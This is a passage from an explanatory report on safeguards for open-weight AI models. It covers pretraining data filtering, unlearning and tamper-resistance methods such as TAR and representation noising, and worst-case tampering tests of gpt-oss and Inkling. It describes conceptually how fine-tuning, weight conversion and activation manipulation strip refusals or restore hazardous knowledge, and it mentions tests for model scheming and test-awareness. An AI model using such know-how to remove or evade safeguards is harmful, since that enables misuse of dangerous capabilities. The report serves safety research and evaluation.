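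Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, was the best of their classifiers at recognising hazardous documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. They used a much smaller model for the main filter and tried adding Claude as a second step. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They think this may be because they had tested the classifiers on AI-generated documents, which differ from real web pages. A developer therefore can't rely on a classifier's test score and has to check the trained model.

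OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model's documentation, quoted in Fortune (2025). Casper and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues, who studied the worst misuse that gpt-oss might allow and found this kind of filtering ineffective. Casper and colleagues infer that success may depend on the details of the filter, but note that companies often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to filter it. OpenAI's filter may have missed too much, or filtering may work less well on a larger and more capable model.

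Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such things. The filters that developers do describe have different targets. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data before training Beam, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

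Some evidence suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens as well as whole documents. If an article about indoor farming mentions food poisoning, for example, a token filter can hide the words about disease and keep the rest. A model can learn from many such fragments together, as OpenAI's early model GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from English web pages that contained French phrases.

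For the largest model, removing medical tokens reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute more than 7,000-fold. Removing whole documents was equivalent to about a 30-fold cut. Both figures were lower for smaller models. The token-filtered model did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, lost a little ability in biology, and lost none in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Restoring the largest model's medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method. But larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their original training. Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest model they tested, so the trend would have to continue far beyond the tested sizes to apply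 to the models that cause most concern.

Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data, but how well it learns depends on whether the filter removes tokens or whole documents. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more harmless questions. The model trained without medical documents learned the distinction badly and refused many harmless questions too.

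### Facts, behaviour and hacking skills

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Casper and colleagues, who include the two lead researchers of *Deep Ignorance*, conclude that removing a whole field of science or engineering can give a model lasting protection, but removing toxic language or narrow scientific topics does not. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge because a precise scientific fact appears in relatively few documents, and a model that has seen none of them is unlikely to produce it. But a model needs no special facts to insult someone or go along with a harmful request.

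Hacking falls in between. It requires some specialised knowledge, but it also draws on skills that any good programmer has, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why a program crashes. A developer that removed everything useful to a hacker would also make the model worse at programming, one of the main reasons people use these models.

Moonshot tried removing a narrower range of material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during training and traced the rise to two sources. One was security-related text in the general data used partway through training. The other was a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming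 tasks.

The company then measured the effect with its own test of whether a model can exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, the released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Someone running the model on their own or rented machines can also give it more than three attempts. The released model is also the one that matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks.

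The rise from 33% to 81% is the more informative comparison, because the model became far better at hacking even though Moonshot had removed the security material from the additional training. Unless the filter missed a great deal, most of the improvement must have come from general training, much of it in programming. Casper and colleagues had listed as an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one. Moonshot's result suggests that it can, but only a little.

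However, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of Kimi K3 and made its cuts only in the later training, so the model could have kept any security knowledge already in Kimi K3. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the first stage of training. A developer that did the same for hacking might get a larger reduction, though it would still have to teach the model to program.

Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid advancing the hacking abilities of freely available models. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7% on the same test, which Moonshot designed and ran itself. The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of V4.1-Flash, which people could already download, to slightly below it. This reduces the marginal risk of the release as measured by that one test, but it does little to protect a hospital from an attacker who has either model.

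### What a filtered model can still do

A filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone gives it while it is running. O'Brien and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered and unfiltered models all performed well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A model with a search tool could find such text by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, also names online retrieval as a limit on what developers can guarantee through training.

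O'Brien and colleagues respond that anyone with a search engine could read the same text without the model, so the model would probably add little. This is reasonable for facts that are easy to find and understand, and they wrote the questions so that a non-expert could answer them easily with the summary at hand. But a would-be attacker is more likely to need help combining several technical papers or working out why an experiment failed. The test cannot show whether a filtered model would do this badly because it lacks the background, or would learn enough from the papers to be useful.

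Other safeguards can make up for part of this weakness. Circuit breaking, for example, further trains a finished model so that hazardous subjects disrupt its internal processing. It made the models worse at answering from the summaries, and combining it with filtering also improved resistance to some other attacks. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried held up when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

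A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from information scattered across their training data. This may be harder in biology. Thinking Machines, which makes the open-weight Inkling models, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of particular experimental findings, such as which conditions and reagents work, which a model learns from specific documents and does not deduce. The company concedes that a model with good general reasoning might recover this knowledge anyway.

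Filtering out dangerous knowledge protects less against hacking than against biological misuse. A model that can run software can try an idea, see at once whether it worked and try another, so it can rediscover much of what a filter removed. In biology, most such trials require a laboratory and may take days or weeks.

Finally, anyone who has the weights can train the model on the missing material. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* ran for 10,000 training steps and took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, and point out that creating WMDP cost more than $200,000. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, because it includes the test questions, which an attacker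 would not need. The papers also came from PubMed, a public medical research database. But detailed material on real weapons should be much harder to collect than papers on a harmless stand-in.

Filtering makes the attacker's task harder. Instead of removing a model's refusals, the attacker has to assemble the equivalent of a specialised course and train the model on it. This would be hardest for novices, whom an unfiltered model might help most. But, as with removing refusals, one skilled person could do the work and share the result.

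### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering also withholds knowledge from people with good reasons to want it, such as vaccine researchers. For closed-weight models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only when it is working for a trusted user. The model's ability to use supplied text would then be an advantage. This approach would not work for open-weight models, because users could connect them to any database.

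Another approach is to let the model learn the dangerous material but try to confine it to a part the developer can remove. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer sets aside some weights before training. Text labelled as hazardous changes only those weights, while ordinary text trains the rest of the model. After training, the developer can delete the set-aside weights and publish what remains. It could also offer vetted users the complete model through its own service, so a single training run would produce both versions.

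Gradient routing's main attraction is that it may not need perfect labels. When an ordinary filter misses a document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. Rathi and Radford explain that with gradient routing, the model could in principle learn from rough labels to do some of the sorting itself. For instance, once the set-aside weights have specialised in virology, an unlabelled virology paper should mostly change those same weights. If the developer then deleted those weights, the model would lose much of what it had learned from the 100 missed documents in the illustrative example.

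In 2025 Shilov and colleagues used a refined version of the method to remove biology from a model they had trained on English Wikipedia. In these early experiments, both they and Cloud and colleagues used language models with fewer than a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size. For the method to work at that scale, the separation would have to hold in a model that learns from vastly more text and finds many more connections between subjects.

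Even a clean separation would have some of the same problems as filtering. Users could still give the published model hazardous text or fine-tune it on the missing subject. The complete model would also need strong protection, because a thief who copied it would get everything the developer had withheld. Deleting part of the model removes only the abilities that depend on that part. If most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill came from learning to program, as Moonshot's figures suggest, much of that skill would probably remain in the weights a developer would want to publish.

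## Can safeguards survive when users can change the model?

A developer can still try to keep people from using a dangerous ability that remains in the published weights. Fine-tuning usually defeats refusal training, so researchers have looked for safeguards with more tamper resistance, meaning that removing them takes more effort, data and computing.

### Why refusal training is shallow

Refusal training uses far less text than pretraining. It trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, adjusting its weights until it refuses similar requests. The model can learn this without forgetting anything, because it only has to recognise a harmful request and refuse it.

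The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence from Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" of changes around abilities that stay intact. Further training can remove this wrapper, which would explain why tampering needs so little data. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to make a model give harmful answers. Casper and colleagues report that standard safety training consistently fails within dozens of fine-tuning steps.

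### Early attempts at something deeper

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training a model so that it adapts easily to its intended uses but poorly to harmful ones. They wanted misuse to require more computing power, data and skill, but did not expect to make it impossible. During training, their method simulates a harmful adaptation, then changes the model's starting weights so that the same adaptation would work less well. They developed it for BERT-style models, an older and much smaller kind of language model.

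Representation noising, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) proposed for chatbots, is meant to scramble harmful material inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text. The method trains the model to predict harmful text badly and to produce activations that look like random noise whenever the text is harmful, while keeping its performance on harmless tasks. If the noise retains no useful information about the harmful text, a tamperer should have to teach the harmful behaviour from the beginning. In the original tests, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

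Unlearning also changes a finished model, but it usually targets knowledge instead of behaviour. Some methods train the model to predict hazardous text badly, and others disrupt its activations when it processes such text. Either can work well until someone fine-tunes the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods with a range of attacks. Casper and colleagues cite that work as part of the evidence that even methods designed to resist tampering have failed quickly.

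A developer could instead implant false information about a hazardous procedure, by editing particular weights or fine-tuning the model on a false account, so that the model confidently gives instructions that don't work. The model must still give the false information when a question is rephrased or approaches the subject from another direction, and current methods don't reliably achieve this. The false information also has to fit with everything else the model has learned. For example, a model trained to give the wrong temperature for a chemical reaction may still be able to work out the right one from facts about related reactions.

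Casper and colleagues also say that belief editing is hard to apply to many facts at once and to combine with other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues saw no clear benefit from using false biology alongside filtering. Belief editing might still help against a few narrow procedures, but a user with a correct source could give it to the model. False beliefs could also mislead people with good reasons to ask.

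### Training against a simulated attacker

The best-known of these methods is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Like self-destructing models, it rehearses attacks during training. In simplified form, the developer looks for the weights w that make this quantity as small as possible:

**a × U(w) − b × average of H(A(w)) over the simulated attackers A**

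- U(w) is the model's loss on useful tasks. Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, so a low U means that the model is still useful.
- A(w) is the set of weights that results when a simulated attacker, A, fine-tunes the model.
- H(A(w)) is the loss on the harmful task after that attack. The minus sign is there because the developer wants this loss to be high.
- a and b set how much the developer cares about usefulness and about resistance.

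Both parts are necessary because a model with random weights would give attackers nothing useful but would also be useless to everyone else. In TAR, U also includes a penalty for changing the model's activations on harmless text, which helps preserve its other abilities.

Calculating exactly how each change to w would affect the outcome of a whole attack would take too much computing, so Tamirisa and colleagues used an approximation. They ran the simulated attack, treated the resulting change in the weights as a fixed shift, and adjusted w so that the shifted model would do worse on the harmful task. They repeated this 750 times.

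The choice of H mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had used the attacker's own loss, as in the formula above. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the simulated attacker did badly for a few steps and then quickly recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they instead made the attacked model as uncertain as possible, so that it spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words, and the simulated attacker failed throughout.

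TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the model's scores on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on a general knowledge test that leaves out related subjects. RMU and LLMU are unlearning methods. The scores after tampering are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default.

| Safeguard | Hazard questions before tampering | Hazard questions after tampering | General knowledge before tampering |
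|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

Tampering almost completely reversed the unlearning, while TAR mostly withstood it. But TAR reduced the model's advantage over guessing on general knowledge by about 30%, a loss few users would accept if they could download a rival model for free. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

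The average in the formula covers only the attackers that the developer simulated. In TAR's training, those attackers fine-tuned the model for 64 steps, and the objective does not reward resistance to an attacker who trains for longer or in a different way. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged this dependence after finding that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning absent from its training, and they suggested that developers could patch such weaknesses as they found them. This is reasonable for a company that controls its model, but copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded would stay unpatched.

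### What happened when others tested them

Representation noising and TAR both did much worse when other researchers tested them. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) first repeated the original attacks on the defended models that the developers had released.

The original test of representation noising used the attacker's training examples in the same order every time, so it always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training settings, the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. They also repeated three attacks that had reportedly failed, or only partly succeeded, against TAR. In the most successful of its five runs, each attack raised the model's score on the biology questions from about 25% to more than 60%.

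The original figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, so they were not necessarily false. But an attacker can repeat a failed attempt and keep the best result, so a defence that works in four runs out of five has still failed. Averaging over different attacks hides the same problem. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, TAR's headline result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one approach using the same data.

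Some of the apparent unlearning also depended on the question format. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any tampering. The developers' second version did not have this weakness, but it became too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

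Further experiments suggested that both methods hid harmful abilities instead of removing them. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour that representation noising was meant to erase. The hazardous knowledge that TAR was meant to remove largely returned after training on text that did not contain it, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked partly by making the first few training steps of an attack unstable, an obstacle that ordinary changes to the attacker's training could overcome.

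They recommend that developers claim only what they have tested, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer giving a model a similar rating would have to state which kinds of tampering the testers tried, how long they trained the model and how much data they used.

According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences have withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps in independent tests, although developers often report thousands or tens of thousands for their own defences. These counts are only roughly comparable because one study may use 8 training examples per step and another 64. Data filtering appears more durable, having withstood 10,000 steps, but that figure comes from its developers' own tests.

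### Newer defences

Defences from 2025 and 2026 have generally not solved the problem. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 variations of each attack on each model. It counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general ability test, since a broken model that agrees to everything is of little use to an attacker. Every model reached at least 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how useful its harmful answers were.

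Five of those models had published defences, including TAR. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on the general test, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. None withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. In a smaller experiment, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as models with 8 billion.

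Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined what happens if an attacker keeps training the model. They surveyed fifteen defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker. Some protect the model only against small changes to its weights, and others are trained against only a short simulated attack. A third approach makes the model lose its general abilities as it learns harmful behaviour. The developer trains in this link before release, but nothing stops further training from breaking it.

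They then built six of the defences into four models and fine-tuned each for up to 3,375 steps, at three training settings. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended up more harmful than it started. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest setting, the defences made almost no difference by the end of training. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on the same harmfulness scale, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

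However, results varied widely across the 72 runs. A defence called VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on one model, Zephyr, although it had already lowered that model's general ability score from 0.664 to 0.425. On another model, harmfulness rose despite VAA, but general ability fell by almost half, so the attacker got a worse model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they acknowledge that VAA might also fail on Zephyr under a longer attack. *TamperTest*, a testing tool, likewise tracks a model throughout fine-tuning, not only before and after.

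If defences fail because developers train them against simulated attacks that are too short, longer simulations could help. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* proposes a method for this called PATCHER. It simulates an attack of 300 steps, records how the weights changed, and reuses that change for the next 1,000 steps of defensive training. Reusing the change saves computation, but PATCHER still takes about 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as ordinary safety training, depending on how the developer runs it.

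PATCHER's developers attacked a small model for 2,000 steps. Harmful requests from one test set then succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 56% after ordinary safety training. The protection weakened when the attacker used more data or drew it from a source that PATCHER's training had not included. On the same requests, PATCHER cut the success rate from 70% to 37% with one unfamiliar dataset, but only from 76% to 71% with another. In the main tests, four-fifths of the attacker's examples were harmless mathematics problems, whereas Zloczower and colleagues used only harmful examples. PATCHER may be progress against longer attacks, but it needs an independent test with a more determined attacker.

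In the same experiments, protection depended heavily on the attacks the developer rehearsed. Rehearsing attacks of 50 steps gave little protection, and increasing the length to 300 steps helped considerably. Further increases brought diminishing returns, possibly because the rehearsed attacks and the later ones used different data.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out a threat besides fine-tuning. People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning and leaves the weights unchanged.

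### Why removing knowledge may not be enough

Even if unlearning removed all of the knowledge from a model, the model might still learn it again quickly. Domenic Rosati, who led the work on representation noising, later helped to prove this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026). The paper constructs a simple mathematical model that contains no information about a task, yet learns it in a single step of training.

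Their explanation is that what a model knows and how fast it learns are separate properties. Many sets of weights produce exactly the same answers but respond differently to further training. Testing only the answers therefore cannot guarantee that tampering will be slow, because the tamperer can first convert the weights to a form that learns faster.

Rosati and colleagues tried this with the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned each model on hazardous biology questions for 293 steps, then tested it on those questions and on others held back from training.

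| Model | Questions used in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with weights in a faster-learning form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |

Converting the weights required almost no resources and did not change the model's answers before fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance, which goes further than their evidence. The filtered model caught up on the questions it had trained on, but a model can memorise those. On the held-back questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the gap shrank from about 15 percentage points to 6. With only three runs per model, the remaining gap is uncertain. An unfiltered model might also learn faster in another form, so the fairest comparison would use the form in which each model learns fastest.

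The attack also took far fewer steps than the 10,000 in the original study, and it used test questions instead of scientific papers. Filtering may still be the most durable safeguard, but its advantage looks less certain than the original results suggested. The number of steps a model withstands is also a less dependable measure than it seemed.

### What resistance buys

A safeguard that lasts for thousands of steps may still be cheap to remove. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of this length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Each 17-hour attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $100 if its two processors rented for $3 an hour each.

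Those models were small, though. Kimi K3 has roughly 400 times as many parameters, so each step would cost far more and require many machines. The total cost would not necessarily rise 400-fold, because a larger model may need more or fewer steps to recover a dangerous ability. The cost also has an upper limit. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that an attacker willing to spend a large share of the original training cost could train a model without the safeguard. The limit is lower if another developer has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards.

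The most serious weakness is that a model's safeguards have to be removed only once. If removal costs $100,000 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost averages $10 per person, and the downloaders pay nothing if the model is given away. They also need no knowledge of machine learning. A safeguard that would stop 99% of the people who want to misuse a model can therefore fail against all of them if one of the remaining 1% shares a stripped copy, as people already do.

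Supporters of tamper resistance can reply that a barrier can be useful without stopping everyone. Most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to remove its safeguards, and a modest defence could prevent them from doing so by accident. Hossain and colleagues found some support for this when they limited an attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its examples harmful. Booster, a defence they tuned for this weaker attack, reduced one model's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but it still failed against the full-strength attack.

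Safeguards that resist removal also give defenders more time to fix their systems. If skilled people needed three months to strip the safeguards from a new model and share it, defenders would gain three months, a substantial addition to an adaptation buffer of four to seven months. A delay of a few hours would be useless. The defences that independent testers have examined so far seem to last much closer to hours than to months, at least for small models.

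Scarce data is a better reason than the cost of computing to hope that safeguards will survive, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle data would be. Someone who wants to undo refusal training needs only some examples of harmful answers, and public datasets contain thousands. But restoring knowledge that a model truly lacks takes accurate material on the subject. Few people could find and check such material for biological weapons, and those who could would need the model's help less. They might also hesitate to share the modified model, because publishing it could attract police attention.

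The need for skill is likely to be a weaker barrier. AI agents are getting better at machine-learning work, including the routine parts of fine-tuning, so people with little expertise may soon be able to attempt what now takes an engineer. An agent could help them run the fine-tuning, but it could not supply unpublished experimental findings.

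## How can a model be tested and audited when anyone can modify it?

Before releasing a model, developers usually test how often it refuses harmful requests and how well it performs dangerous tasks. These results are a fair guide for a closed-weight model, because the public will use the same model the testers used. People who download an open-weight model can modify it before using it, and current safeguards do little to stop them. The developer therefore needs to know what modified versions could do, including ones nobody has made yet.

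### Why ordinary tests understate the danger

Most safety tests use only prompts. Testers ask for harmful things in as many ways as they can think of and record the worst answers. They cannot try every prompt, since there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* points out. A run of good answers therefore doesn't prove that a model can't behave badly, and the worst answer testers find is only a lower bound on the harm it could do.

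With open weights the true figure may be much higher, because attackers can tamper with the model as well as prompt it. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to recover it with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The original model answered 70% of the hazard questions correctly, where guessing scores 25%. The method that best balanced unlearning against general ability cut this to 26%. The strongest prompt attack raised it only to 28%, while tampering raised it to 66%. A tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

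Six of the other seven methods also failed, with scores between 57% and 71% after tampering. TAR was the exception, at 36%, but the TAR model's writing was often not fluent.

Che and colleagues found that tampering is a useful test even for closed models. Fine-tuning attacks generally recovered more of a model's suppressed capabilities than the best prompt attack did, so a developer can use them to make a cautious estimate of what prompts not yet invented might achieve. They want AI developers to leave a safety margin, as structural engineers do when they design buildings to carry several times the expected load.

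Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They measured it for hacking and for hazardous biology and chemistry in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap widened as the models grew, probably because larger models know more, while refusals hide a large model's knowledge about as well as a small one's. If so, ordinary tests are most misleading for the most capable models, and a developer cannot assume that a large model is safe to publish because a small one from the same family was.

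### How a worst-case test works

In a worst-case test, a developer modifies its own model as an attacker might. Staff remove the refusals from an internal copy and may also train it to be better at a dangerous subject. They measure what the copy can do and compare it with other models before deciding whether to publish the original.

A test's result depends on which attacker the developer imitates. A hobbyist might spend a hundred dollars on fine-tuning, while a government could spend millions. Users may also merge the model with another, compress it to run on a smaller machine, or steer its activations while it runs, so Tse and colleagues advise developers to assess a range of possible variants. They add that auditors need full access to the weights and internal states, so an outside tester who can only chat with the model cannot run the most important test.

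Even a worst-case test shows only what one team achieved with the data and methods it had, and a better-equipped team might achieve more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

Whether a modified model passes can also depend on which models it is compared with. Comparing it with a closed model whose danger the developer has already assessed helps show whether the modified model is dangerous in absolute terms. Comparing it with other open-weight models shows the marginal risk of publishing it.

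### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before publishing the models that August. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the company's "High" level of danger in hacking, or in biology and chemistry. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether releasing gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

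In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested an open-weight model by modifying it as an attacker might. They assumed a skilled team that could collect specialised data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They also used OpenAI's own training methods, which few real attackers could match. They cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability, then trained further versions for biology and hacking. OpenAI did not release these versions, and the researchers described their methods only in outline.

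The biology results show that testing only the released model can miss a lot. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored higher than the researchers estimated human experts would. The modified model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at that weakness.

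Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with a closed-weight model, a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

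The modified model was also generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though often by a small margin. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model did about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss did without a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability available from open-weight models.

Training the model for hacking achieved much less. After training on 264 practice challenges from security competitions, its score on professional-level challenges rose by no more than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the released model had never refused a hacking task in these tests. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach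 too soon.

Wallace and colleagues also considered an attacker who keeps trying. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching downloaded software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

OpenAI published the weights after its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the modified model had not reached High in either area.

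Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same malicious training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Other features of the study could have made gpt-oss look safer. The training data was small and covered only some of the relevant skills, the model had only basic tools, and nobody restored the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the biology tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

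SecureBio gave outside help, but OpenAI set the danger threshold, judged that o3 fell below it, designed the attack and made the decision. The result also covers only the methods of 2025, and someone may later find a way to draw more capability from gpt-oss, as happened with Llama-3-405B. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might eventually reach High.

### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

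Thinking Machines used a similar approach before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. Its own staff tested the models' knowledge of hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. They also tested many other kinds of misuse, including harmful requests made in 17 languages through text, images and audio. They paired these requests with harmless ones that looked similar, presumably to check that the models did not refuse anything suspicious.

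Four outside organisations also had early access:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make Inkling break the company's rules for its behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for signs of scheming and sabotage, and for whether the model could tell when it was being tested.

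According to Thinking Machines, none of them found abilities that would meaningfully add to the real-world risk from existing open-weight models or, where relevant, safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have.

Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated its tests of dangerous abilities. The modified versions provided no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to other open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk.

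This test was weaker than OpenAI's in one important respect. Thinking Machines describes training its models to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to get better at the dangerous tasks. The Inkling study therefore provides less evidence about what a well-funded attacker could achieve. In explaining its decision, the company also gives conclusions without scores, which makes it hard to judge how close the models came to a worrying level. The four outside testers do not provide an independent check on the fine-tuning study, because Thinking Machines ran it itself.

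The company also judged Inkling mainly against models that people could already download. That was reasonable in July 2026, when stronger open-weight models were available, but a developer could use the same argument to publish a very dangerous model once a rival had published a similar one. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to also consider absolute risk, since small increases can add up over successive releases.

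Thinking Machines looked beyond test scores and considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful abilities easier to use. It also says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

### What other developers report

Published tests of this kind are rare. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten models from the developers with the most-downloaded open releases of 2025. For six of the models, it described some selection or filtering of training data. The shortest descriptions, for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, were one to three sentences long, while Granite 3.3 had a dedicated section. Only gpt-oss came with a tampering test. Documentation for image and video generators was similarly sparse, and only the reports on FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned choosing training data for safety.

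Casper and colleagues describe their survey as qualitative, and Inkling came too late to be included. Companies may also have run tests they did not publish, but unpublished tests can't help a hospital or business choose a model. Even for a large developer like Meta, Che and colleagues found no mention of tampering in the published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

Developers have little commercial reason to publish the results of worst-case tests. A clean result may reassure a few careful customers, but evidence of a serious danger gives critics an argument against release.

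### What auditors found in GLM-5.3

Open weights make one part of auditing easier because anyone with suitable machines can test the model without asking the developer, and the developer cannot change it during the test. The AI security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on hardware of its own choosing for its evaluation, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

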